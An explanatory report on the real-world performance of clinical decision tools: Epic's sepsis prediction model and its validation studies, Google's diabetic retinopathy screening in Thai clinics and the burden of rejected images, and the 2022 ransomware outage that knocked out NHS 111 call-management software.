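The first version of the model is a logistic regression. It assigns a weight to each fact about the patient, including treatments such as antibiotics, and converts the weighted sum into a score from 0 to 100. Epic fitted the weights to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

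The software recalculates a patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes throughout a hospital stay, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also interrupts staff about more patients without it. After an alert, a nurse or doctor still has to examine the patient and decide whether to order tests, fluids or antibiotics.

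### Why hospitals switched it on

Epic did not charge for the model, and US health agencies judge hospitals partly on sepsis. Hospitals could also earn money by adopting it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes an "honor roll" program, launched in 2017, that paid health systems up to $1 million for using predictive algorithms and making other upgrades. The program required a sepsis model. Epic said that a model from another supplier or one built in-house would also qualify, but hospitals using Epic's records system already had access to Epic's model for free.

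Epic's information sheet reported good accuracy, and there was little independent evidence to check that claim. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* notes that Epic kept its accuracy data on a website for customers, so outside researchers could not easily examine them.

A hospital could still test the model on its own patients first. MetroHealth in Cleveland ran it silently for nine months, according to a presentation published by the Ohio Hospital Association (2021). At a threshold of 5, it would have produced fewer than 12 alerts a day in the emergency department. Among patients with a suspected infection, it flagged 89.5% of those who later died or spent three days in intensive care. Just over half of the alerts came before the patient received antibiotics. These results were a reasonable basis for trying the alerts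 in MetroHealth's emergency department, but weak evidence for using them on another hospital's wards.

### The Michigan validation

Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published their validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and excluded those in which staff could have received the model's alerts. The researchers counted patients as septic if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one failing organ within six hours of each other. They used only the model's scores from before sepsis began.

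The Michigan researchers' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the septic patients. The share of alerts that were correct follows from these counts:

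2,552 septic − 1,709 missed = 843 correctly flagged

843 ÷ 6,971 flagged = 12%

Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation reports that if staff reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

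The 843 septic patients whom the model flagged include many whom doctors had recognized without help. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics on time, so an alert might have made a difference to about one in 38 of all flagged patients, septic or not. Those 183 are 7% of all the septic patients. Of the 1,709 septic patients the model missed, about 60% got timely antibiotics anyway and about 680 did not. In total, roughly 860 septic patients were treated late, and the model flagged 21% of them. It flagged septic patients who were treated on time at almost twice that rate (39%).

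### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It said doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher threshold, and that each hospital should tune the model before using it.

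Tuning the alert threshold matters, but it could not have solved this problem. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model already missed two-thirds of cases. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients and alert staff later. EHRIntelligence describes another study in which clinicians had acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher thresholds. With thresholds of 8 to 10, the model could have identified only 13% to 20% of patients early enough to be useful. The AUROC also does not depend on the threshold, and a model with an AUROC of 0.63 gives a hospital poor options across the whole range of thresholds.

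Epic's best argument is that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Over the 319 days of the study, that is about four patients a week, while the model newly flagged 22 patients a day. If each assessment took ten minutes, staff would spend a little over six hours for each late-treated patient they found. A hospital might well consider that worthwhile for a disease as deadly as sepsis. But the calculation assumes that staff keep responding carefully when 37 of every 38 assessments make no difference, and that an alert would have led them to treat the patient sooner.

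The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic's stated purpose for the model supports his criticism, because Epic said the model was for patients who are hard to recognize, and a model trained on the moment of intervention learns to predict when doctors will act.

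### Predictions that follow the doctor

Suppose a woman on a surgical ward has a mild fever and a score of 4. At 10:10 her doctor suspects an infection, orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics. At 10:20 the software recalculates the score, which rises to 9 because of the antibiotics and triggers an alert. At 13:00 her kidneys begin to fail and she meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that compares the alert with the criteria would count this as a prediction made 2 hours and 40 minutes early, even though the alert came ten minutes after the doctor acted.

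Researchers call this label leakage. The model appears more accurate than it is because its inputs already reflect a clinician's judgment about the patient. This can happen even when the inputs exclude treatments, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on this. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. (High lactate in the blood can mean that organs are short of oxygen.) The researchers took each patient's highest score up to three different cutoffs:

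| Scores counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Septic patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row looks excellent but includes scores from patients who were already septic. The last row is the most relevant to an early warning, and it shows that the model did no better than chance.

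Some of the fall in the last row has other causes. Records contain less information early in a hospital stay, with a median of 22 orders compared with 79 by the time patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the simple model did not use orders, the harder task of predicting sepsis earlier could explain more than half of the fall in Epic's AUROC. The method may also slightly understate performance, because a patient without sepsis could have days of scores in which to reach a high one, while a septic patient's scores stopped at the first order.

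Even so, hospitals wanted a model that could do this harder task. Singh's earlier counts are consistent with these results. The model flagged 21% of late-treated patients in one study and 20% of septic patients before any order in the other. Of the four kinds of order, blood cultures made the most difference. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before a culture, and 0.61 when they counted only scores from before fluids. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection.

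### Switching off the alerts in April 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first patient with COVID-19 arrived, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts. Nurses had reported that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by one of the paper's authors, made the decision. The paper attributes the alerts to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. COVID-19 causes fever, so a fever had become a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis.

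This can happen without any change to the formula. In an invented example, the model flags 60% of patients with bacterial sepsis, 40% of those with COVID-19 and 10% of everyone else.

| Patients | Before: number | Before: flagged | During: number | During: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial sepsis | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 95 | 320 | 32 |
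| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 650 | 170 |

During the pandemic, the hospital had 35% fewer patients but 36% more alerts. The share of alerts that were for bacterial sepsis fell from 24% (30 of 125) before the pandemic to 11% (18 of 170) during it. A nurse who had learned to take the alerts seriously would then have found them wrong about nine times out of ten.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks after that case, the number of patients had fallen from 10,159 to 6,634 because the hospitals had canceled planned operations, but alerts had risen from 953 a day to 1,363. At the earlier rate, 6,634 patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day.

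It is less certain that the model's accuracy had fallen, because Wong and colleagues did not measure it. They note that the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share triggered alerts. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model distinguished septic patients from others about equally well with and without COVID-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly. If accuracy had not fallen, raising the alert threshold might have been an alternative to shutting the model down, but nobody had the data to choose a threshold in the first weeks of a new disease.

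There was a good case for the pause in any event. Even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections. The pause also probably did little harm. At the rate found in 2018 and 2019, it would have removed alerts for about four patients a week who were treated late. The software kept calculating scores in the background, so researchers could analyze them later.

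Neither account describes a special fallback procedure. Presumably nurses went on measuring vital signs, and doctors went on ordering cultures and antibiotics when they suspected an infection. The Michigan studies suggest that staff were already finding most septic patients through this ordinary care. It might work less well in a hospital where staff had come to wait for the alert. No published figures show whether Michigan's patients waited longer for antibiotics during the pause.

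There is also no sign that anyone did a look-back review of patients the model missed while the alerts were on. Such a review would have been hard, since reviewers would have needed to find patients whose doctors held back because no alert appeared, and medical records seldom include the reason a doctor did not act.

### What changed in version 2

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before Michigan's validation came out, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also changed its definition of sepsis. The new definition, Sepsis-3, is an international consensus that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Its inputs still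 include drugs and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so label leakage remains possible.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It followed 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four US health systems that had just switched versions. All four had used version 1 for live alerts until then, so Michigan must have ended its pause. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of septic patients.

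| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Correct alerts | Septic cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. When version 1 also caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. More importantly, version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. For the patients it correctly flagged, version 2 was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

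The wide range of thresholds supports Epic's advice to tune the model locally. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss far more patients than it expected. Results also vary with the patients a hospital treats. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains that, in an earlier study of nine hospitals, version 1 did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several other conditions.

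The last column of the table covers patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, so the researchers excluded these cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's septic patients (60% of the remaining 70%) and between 48% and 54% at the other three sites. Staff may recognize many of these patients on arrival, but they should know that the model has no reliable score for them.

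Sepsis-3 also depends on what clinicians do. In this study, a suspected infection meant that somebody had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a septic patient whom everyone overlooked would count as not having sepsis. And because the alerts were live, a false alarm could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient qualify as a case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch, which makes a large distortion of this kind unlikely.

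The definition may also put the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. Readers of a short case description probably suspect sepsis sooner than a doctor with twenty patients would. Still, a model can flag sepsis several hours before the patient meets Sepsis-3 without giving a good clinician any new information, so the comparison with clinicians' own orders is more informative.

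False alarms remain common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covers 31,951 hospitalizations, found an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) also concluded that version 2 gives some advance warning but false alarms may limit its usefulness unless hospitals choose thresholds carefully.

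By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the model, but more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

None of these evaluations of version 2 shows whether fewer patients die. Epic has cited reductions in sepsis mortality after hospitals adopted its first model, including 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale. These before-and-after comparisons can mislead if the alerts change who gets a diagnosis. Suppose 20 of 100 septic patients die in a year. The next year, the same number die in a similar group of 100, but alerts lead doctors to diagnose another 25 patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies. Mortality falls from 20% to 17%, although the alerts have saved nobody.

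The evidence is somewhat better for a rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Mortality was about 19% lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. But the comparison was not randomized. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival.

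*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. If 15 in 100 patients would have died without an alert system, that would mean about 12 deaths with one. This is encouraging for sepsis alerts in general, but it does not show whether a particular model works on a hospital's wards, where sepsis is harder to predict than in patients who arrive with it.

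In 2024, a company other than Epic received the first FDA authorization for an AI sepsis tool, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency*. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced clearance for a tool that monitors patients continuously (Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). Bayesian Health used the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but does not usually require a trial showing that fewer patients die.

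## Eye screening in Thailand: what happens when the algorithm refuses an image

Epic's sepsis model scores even newly arrived patients, although Epic advises hospitals not to use those scores. Google's software for reading photographs of the retina, by contrast, gives no result if a photograph falls below its quality threshold. In Thai clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, and the patients affected had to see a specialist elsewhere.

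### Screening before and after the software

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents it. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Half of the ophthalmologists practice in Bangkok. Most patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists typically work.

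Nurses at local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist. Before the software arrived, according to Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches and typically had an answer in one to two weeks. They sometimes sent worrying ones by instant message and usually had an answer within days. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the process could take up to ten weeks. Most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but could not tell how severe it was.

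With the software, the nurse uploads the photographs and should get a result within ten minutes, while the patient is still there. Beede's team visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months to observe and interview nurses. A separate study measured the software's accuracy at the same time.

Some of their findings were encouraging. Nurses could immediately refer patients with signs of disease. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool. Several nurses hoped its results would support their own readings, which doctors often dismissed.

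### One rejected photograph

Suppose a market trader goes to her clinic for eye screening. The room is bright, so her pupils stay small and one photograph comes out dark at the edge. Each image takes 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. The software returns "ungradable", and does so again when the nurse retries. The nurse sees no sign of disease, but the study's original rules require her to refer the trader to an ophthalmologist. The trader has to travel 100 km and lose another day's work.

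The new process is worse for the trader. Before the software arrived, the nurse would have emailed the photograph, and the trader would probably have waited at home for a specialist's answer. The refusal is defensible, because the dark area could hide early disease that the nurse can't see, but it is harder to justify sending the trader on a long journey before any specialist has looked at the photograph.

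The trader is an invented example, but such referrals frustrated nurses in the study, who sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected images. Slow connections added to the delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

### Extra referrals among 1,000 patients

Suppose the software refuses 20% of patients, and 10% of patients have sight-threatening disease, both among those it refuses and among those it grades. Among the patients it grades, suppose it flags 91.4% of those with such disease and wrongly flags 4.6% of those without it, the rates from a later Thai trial. The clinic refers every patient the software flags or refuses.

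| Result | Patients | With sight-threatening disease | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 800 | 80 | 106 |
| Refused | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 306 |

If the software had graded all 1,000 patients equally well, the clinic would have referred 133, so the refusals add 173 referrals. They also protect some patients. If the software had graded the 200 patients whose photographs it refused, it would have missed about two of the 20 with disease, or ten if the poor photographs meant it found only half. Whether the extra referrals are worthwhile depends heavily on how accurately the software would grade the photographs it refuses.

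The burden also changes a lot with the refusal rate. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, puts the share of images rejected in Thailand at 8% to 39%. On the same assumptions, that would mean 69 to 338 extra referrals.

Some patients are more likely than others to be refused, however. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that the same software refused 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Some refused patients need an ophthalmologist for a condition other than retinopathy. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders called ungradable had cataracts.

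Most people whose images are ungradable may still turn out to have no retinopathy. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% still had ungradable images. These people had only recently been diagnosed with diabetes, so people who have had it longer would probably have more retinopathy.

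### How refusals raise measured accuracy

Accuracy studies often count only the images that the software grades. If it refuses the hardest ones, its measured accuracy rises, but the refusals burden patients and clinics. Regulators give developers little reason to measure that burden, because approval in the US and Europe focuses mainly on accuracy, as MIT Technology Review points out. Brant and colleagues state that Google set the quality threshold to favor diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose a different one.

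A German study shows how large the effect can be. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested a different product, IDx-DR, on 1,716 patients at a specialized diabetes center. Staff did not use drops to widen the patients' pupils. The software refused 438 patients because of image quality, and another 133 lacked the photographs it needed. Of the 313 patients with moderate or severe retinopathy, 183 got a result and 130 did not. The software correctly flagged 165, which gives two very different figures for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it found:

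165 ÷ 183 graded = 90%

165 ÷ 313 in total = 53%

The second figure counts every patient without a result as missed. If all 130 of them had an eye examination, the clinic would find 295 of the 313, or 94%. Safety therefore depends largely on whether the ungraded patients reach an ophthalmologist. Referring them all would be expensive, because it would bring total referrals to 900 of the clinic's 1,716 patients.

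The researchers ran a second product, RetCAD, on the same photographs. RetCAD warns about poor image quality but still gives a severity score. At the manufacturer's threshold, it would have led to only 369 referrals but missed 13 severe cases. At a much lower threshold, it would have led to 766 referrals and missed two severe cases, the same number that IDx-DR missed. This makes a good case for giving clinics a score along with a warning. But the researchers chose the lower threshold using these same patients, so that threshold may work less well for other patients.

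### What the team and clinics changed

During the Thai study, the team changed the rule for rejected photographs so that eye specialists reviewed them together with the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but she gives no figures.

The Indian results suggest how much such a review could achieve. In a sample of 4,537 photographs, the software refused 947, while a panel of ophthalmologists considered only 596 ungradable. The panel could therefore read at least 351 (37%) of the refused photographs. At that rate, a specialist could read the photographs of about 74 of the 200 refused patients in the earlier example and might spare 67 of them the journey. The other 126 would still need a better photograph or an examination. At two minutes each,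 reviewing all 200 would take under seven hours, much less time than examining 200 patients.

Clinics may be able to take a better photograph on the same day. Those in the Indian program take up to three photographs of each eye and, if none is gradable, widen the pupils with drops. If an eye is still ungradable, they refer the patient. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a similar sequence in primary care, with a human reading as a further backup. The drops take time and blur the patient's vision for some hours, but they are usually less trouble than a trip to a distant hospital.

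Lighting and internet problems were harder to solve. Beede wrote that AI systems need training on the conditions found in real clinics. Her team began workshops in which nurses and retina specialists designed new procedures for future sites. Another suggestion was to train nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 review, credits immediate feedback with reducing ungradable images in the later Thai trial, in which some patients also had eye drops. But in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on that trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) noted that slow connections and problems with cameras and operators still had no validated solutions.

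### The accuracy trial and later programs

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which ran at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020 and included 7,651 patients in its analysis. The software gave referral advice on the spot, and regional retina specialists read every image as a safety check. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

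The software detected sight-threatening disease in 91.4% of the patients who had it, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. Both cleared about 95% of the patients without it. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients because of retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

This is strong evidence that the software can read gradable photographs about as well as a specialist, but weaker evidence about how the process would work without specialists supporting it. Yuan and Lee point out that the people who normally grade images in Thailand's program are not retina specialists. They also warn that patients may be unable to get specialist care after a referral, however accurate the software is.

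By March 2026, Google's software had provided more than a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia, according to *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026). In the Indian sample, collected from 2019 to 2023, it found 97% of the cases of the most advanced retinopathy in gradable photographs. It graded the other 3% as moderate, so those patients got referrals too. But it rejected 20.9% of the photographs, about the same share as in the Thai clinics.

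The best recent evidence on what happens after screening comes from a randomized trial of AI-supported screening in Tanzania, which involved 2,378 people at 24 hospitals (LSHTM, *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*, 2026). Among those who needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% after standard screening, so most people in both groups did not attend in that time. A Xinhua report carried by 焦作网, *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026), adds that those who attended waited an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the other. The researchers think part of the difference came from giving results and advice in person instead of by phone weeks later.

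Oman's health ministry reports that its AI program has screened more than 43,000 patients, referred about 30% of them and cut waiting lists at specialist eye clinics by 87% (Subash (2026), in *Oman turns to AI to tackle diabetes-related blindness*). These figures don't separate the software's effect from that of other changes.

### When to refuse, and who takes the case

A tool can also refuse too rarely. In the Indian public-health study that reported the cataracts, human graders called 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and the software flagged only 8% of those. It also found only about a quarter of the macular edema cases (swelling of the central retina). A clinic with this software would have few refusals to handle, but some patients could go home reassured by a result from a photograph that a human grader would have called ungradable, with no warning that anything was wrong.

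Image quality is only one possible reason to refuse an image, since even a clear photograph can show an unusual eye. Obvious disease can also be visible in a blurred one. Some researchers therefore train systems to defer, or pass a case to a clinician, when the clinician is likely to do better. If the software has a 15% chance of error on an image and a specialist has a 5% chance, deferring 100 such cases would avoid about ten errors. If the software's chance of error were 4%, deferring would add work and slightly increase errors.

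*Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a test of a model that reads three-dimensional retinal scans and flags uncertain cases for specialist review. In a real screening program, its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity all exceeded 90%. The result is promising, but high overall accuracy doesn't show that the model flagged the cases it would otherwise have got wrong. To test that, researchers would need to compare its errors on flagged and unflagged cases, and check whether specialists did better than the model on the flagged ones.

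The German study offers some support for the basic idea, because RetCAD was more accurate on images it scored as higher quality. The study also shows why the choice of clinician matters. An ophthalmologist with only the photographs could grade 71% of patients and found 78% of the moderate and severe disease among them. IDx-DR found 90% among the patients it graded, though the two groups of patients were not identical. A specialist with the same poor photograph may not be much of a safeguard, and some patients need an examination. A system trained on the decisions of experienced retina specialists could also defer too often in a clinic where the only available reader is a general doctor.

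Whoever takes the deferred cases needs enough time for them. Suppose a hospital can see 200 referrals a month but receives 306 a month, as in the earlier example. After six months, 636 people would be waiting, more than three months' work. If the hospital saw patients in order of arrival, people with detected disease would wait behind others referred only because their photograph was blurred. If it saw the detected cases first, the 20 patients with undetected disease whose images were refused would wait even longer.

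In November 2026, a press release on the news site Sanook, *สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา* (2026), announced that Thailand's health ministry and the drug company Bayer aimed to have AI screen 4 million people for retinal disease. A refusal rate of 20% would leave 800,000 people without a result, or more than 500 for each of the country's 1,500 ophthalmologists. Repeat photographs and remote review could reduce that number considerably, but clinics would need staff for both. Clinics would also need to know which patients never reached the hospital. The Thai researchers Ruamviboonsuk, Thongthong and Amornpetchsathaporn have worked on this in *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking*.

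## NHS 111 in August 2022: telephone triage on pen and paper

NHS 111 is England's urgent-care phone line. In August 2022, a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organization's files and demand payment, knocked out the software that most 111 services used to manage calls. This was a bigger problem than the Thai clinics had, since they could still use the retinal software for other patients when it refused a photograph. The 111 staff noticed the outage at once and fell back on pen and paper, which many were still using almost three weeks later.

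### Two programs behind each call

NHS 111 received about 60,000 calls a day in July 2022, according to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, August 2022* (2022). The health advisers who answer these calls are not clinicians and read questions from a screen.

The questions come from NHS Pathways, the decision support in this case. NHS England's *NHS Pathways clinical enquiries management process* describes it as a set of linked algorithms, with questions about life-threatening problems first and less urgent ones later. Each path ends in a "disposition", which specifies the level of care the caller needs and how soon.

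Adastra, made by the software company Advanced, manages the case. Suppose a woman calls on a Tuesday evening about her father's stomach pain. The adviser works through the questions in Pathways and reaches the disposition that her father should speak to a GP within two hours. Adastra passes the case to the out-of-hours service, where a doctor opens it, looks at the father's medical record and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. The father's GP practice gets a report the next morning.

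The two programs are separate, but Pathways can't run by itself in normal use. Software suppliers license it and build it into their own products, and NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a class 1 medical device* states that it needs a host system. A call center that loses its host system can therefore lose the triage questions too, unless it has another way to run them.

### From one login to a national outage

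The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives the fullest account of the attack in its *Penalty Notice* (2025), which fined Advanced £3.08 million. The attacker used a valid username and password to log in to Staffplan, another Advanced product, which did not require a second proof of identity. Adastra did require one, but this did not protect it from someone already inside Advanced's network. The attacker then probably exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two years earlier.

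| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2022, 20:50 | The attacker logs in to Staffplan. |
| 4 August, 02:05 | The ransomware starts to run. |
| 4 August, about 07:00 | 111 services lose Adastra. |
| 5 August | Advanced notifies all customers who may be affected. |
| 19 August | Advanced reports that it has finished its own security checks and will send the evidence to the NHS and the National Cyber Security Centre. |
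| 22 August | The first customer reconnects. |
| May 2023 | The last customer regains access. |

Advanced took its systems offline, rebuilt them and reconnected customers one at a time. Nine products went down, including three that Advanced had switched off only as a precaution. The outage affected 658 organizations and lasted 18 to 284 days, depending on the product.

Adastra's customers were among the first to reconnect. Pulse (2022) reported that the London and South Central ambulance services had reconnected and that out-of-hours providers would follow. The Isle of Wight had no access until 26 August. Customers could not reconnect until the NHS had reviewed Advanced's security evidence, according to Digital Health's *Advanced issues status updates on products affected by cyber-attack* (2022). The review lengthened the outage, though a second infection could have caused a much longer delay.

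### What stopped and what carried on

London Ambulance Service told its board that the outage had not affected the phones but that its 111 teams had switched to paper and "alternative software". Three 111 providers that hosted their own copies of Adastra kept working electronically, according to NHS England's *IUC ADC August 2022* (2022), a collection of comments from the organizations that supply 111 data. Other providers used different software.

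Even these services had trouble passing patients to other providers. Practice Plus Group, one of the three with its own Adastra, struggled with the number and complexity of manual referrals. The ambulance service for Kent, Medway and Sussex used another product, but its bookings fell because an out-of-hours provider that received them had lost access to Adastra.

The outage disrupted handover to other services most. PSNC's *NHS 111 referrals outage* (2022), a notice to pharmacies, warned that many 111 services could not send electronic referrals, so staff were using phone calls and email. According to a letter to London GPs obtained by Pulse, 111 would book by phone where possible and otherwise tell patients where to go. Pulse also reported that GP practices had stopped receiving the usual next-morning reports, which out-of-hours organizations began to email instead. National disease surveillance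 also lost some 111 data, according to UKHSA's *Remote Health Advice Syndromic Surveillance System Bulletin (England) 2022 Week 31* (2022).

It is less clear what happened to the triage questions. HUC, which ran 111 in Hertfordshire and several neighboring areas, said that its staff worked on paper and third-party systems, but not whether those systems included Pathways. The South East Coast Ambulance Service's *CAD Outage Paper Working Procedure* (2023) mentions a stand-alone version called NHS Pathways Solo. Some call centers may have used something similar in 2022, in which case their advisers still had the questions in the right order and wrote only the answers on paper.

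Without Pathways, call handlers can record a call on paper, but they have no algorithm to select the next question. At BADGER, an out-of-hours provider that uses Adastra, the fallback procedure is for the call handler to write down the patient's details and current condition, and for a clinician to decide where the call should go (*Manual Call Sheets*, 2023). Clinical judgment may be safer than the algorithm for an unusual case, but every call then needs a clinician, and clinicians are likely to be working slowly during an outage too.

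Almost three weeks into the outage, GPs still could not see patients' medical records during urgent consultations or send prescriptions to pharmacies automatically, according to a news report carried by Patient Safety Learning. A doctor without drug warnings or the patient's record depends on what the patient remembers, as did the staff who missed the veteran's prednisone.

Nobody seems to have counted prescribing errors during the Adastra outage, but a hospital study gives some idea of the risk. In an abstract from the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019), Mehta, Sloss and colleagues describe a London critical care unit that moved its prescribing to paper during an unplanned outage. They compared the paper charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked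 only some of the charts. The comparison doesn't show how many errors the unit would have made with its software running.

### Slower calls and missing figures

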